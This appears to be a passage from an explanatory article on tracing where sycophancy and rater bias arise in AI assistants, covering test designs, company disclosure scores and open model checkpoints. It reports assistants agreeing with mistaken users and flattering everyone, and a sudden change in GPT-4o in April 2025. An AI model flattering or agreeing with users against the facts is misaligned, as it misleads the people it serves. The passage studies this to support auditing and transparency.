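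- **A population survey** works for matters of opinion. If 60% of raters prefer the space-race account of the moon landing but only 45% of parents do, the raters are skewed compared with parents. The survey can't show which account is better.
- **A matched-pair test** uses prompts that differ only in something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the party a mistaken user supports. It can reveal unequal treatment without anyone having to agree on the ideal answer, but it misses a fault that affects both versions equally. An assistant that flatters everyone would pass.

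An investigator can also apply these standards to the finished assistant, but that can only show that it is biased. To find the source, they have to apply the same standard to the raters' choices, the reward model and the base model.

### What can outsiders find out?

Outsiders can run many of these tests on a closed assistant such as ChatGPT. They can measure how often it agrees with mistaken users, compare one version with the next, and show its answers to several groups of people to see whether any of them like this agreement. But they can't tell which stage of training caused it, even after a sudden change between versions like the one in GPT-4o in April 2025.

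Four disclosures would help:

- **Rater demographics** would let outsiders recruit a similar pool, and a contrasting one, to judge the same answers.
- **Rating guidelines** would let them test the instructions separately from the people.
- **Intermediate checkpoints**, the copies saved between stages, would show when the bias appeared.
- **Sample preference data** would show whether the answers differed in the relevant way and which ones won. Anonymous rater numbers and timestamps would make the sample much more useful.

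The largest AI companies disclose little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 34 of them about the data, computing and methods used to build a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of the 34. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which gives the detailed scores for OpenAI's o3 model, lists the instructions for people who produce training data as "Not disclosed". OpenAI also scored zero on disclosing those people's pay, location and labour protections. The index covers models from 2025, so it doesn't show what the companies disclose about their newest ones.

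Companies are more open about how they want their models to behave. Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic 100% and OpenAI 75% on the indicators for this. Outsiders can therefore read the goals without knowing what the raters were told. IBM met all 34 indicators about how it built its model, so a company can disclose much more. Even if a company met every indicator, outsiders couldn't run all the tests above, because no indicator covers raters' ages or politics, or access to intermediate checkpoints.

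The summaries of training content that companies publish under the European Union's AI Act are also very general. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text from public sources, partnerships, synthetic data and "human-generated text". That last category doesn't separate example answers from ratings or identify who produced either. Regulators may be able to obtain more detail privately, but that wouldn't let outsiders repeat the tests.

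Open projects provide much more. For *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), researchers downloaded copies of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, OLMo 3.1 and Tülu 3 from successive training stages in autumn 2026, without having to request access. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports separate test results after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model, released with its data mixtures, training code and copies from six stages, three of them before SFT.

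These releases are very useful for finding the stage at which a bias appears, but they are less informative about human raters when a language model supplied some of the preference ratings, as with Tülu 3. PRISM is one of the few public preference datasets with detailed rater demographics. An outsider could train copies of OLMo on ratings from different groups in PRISM to see how raters can affect a model, but this wouldn't show how OpenAI's raters affected ChatGPT.
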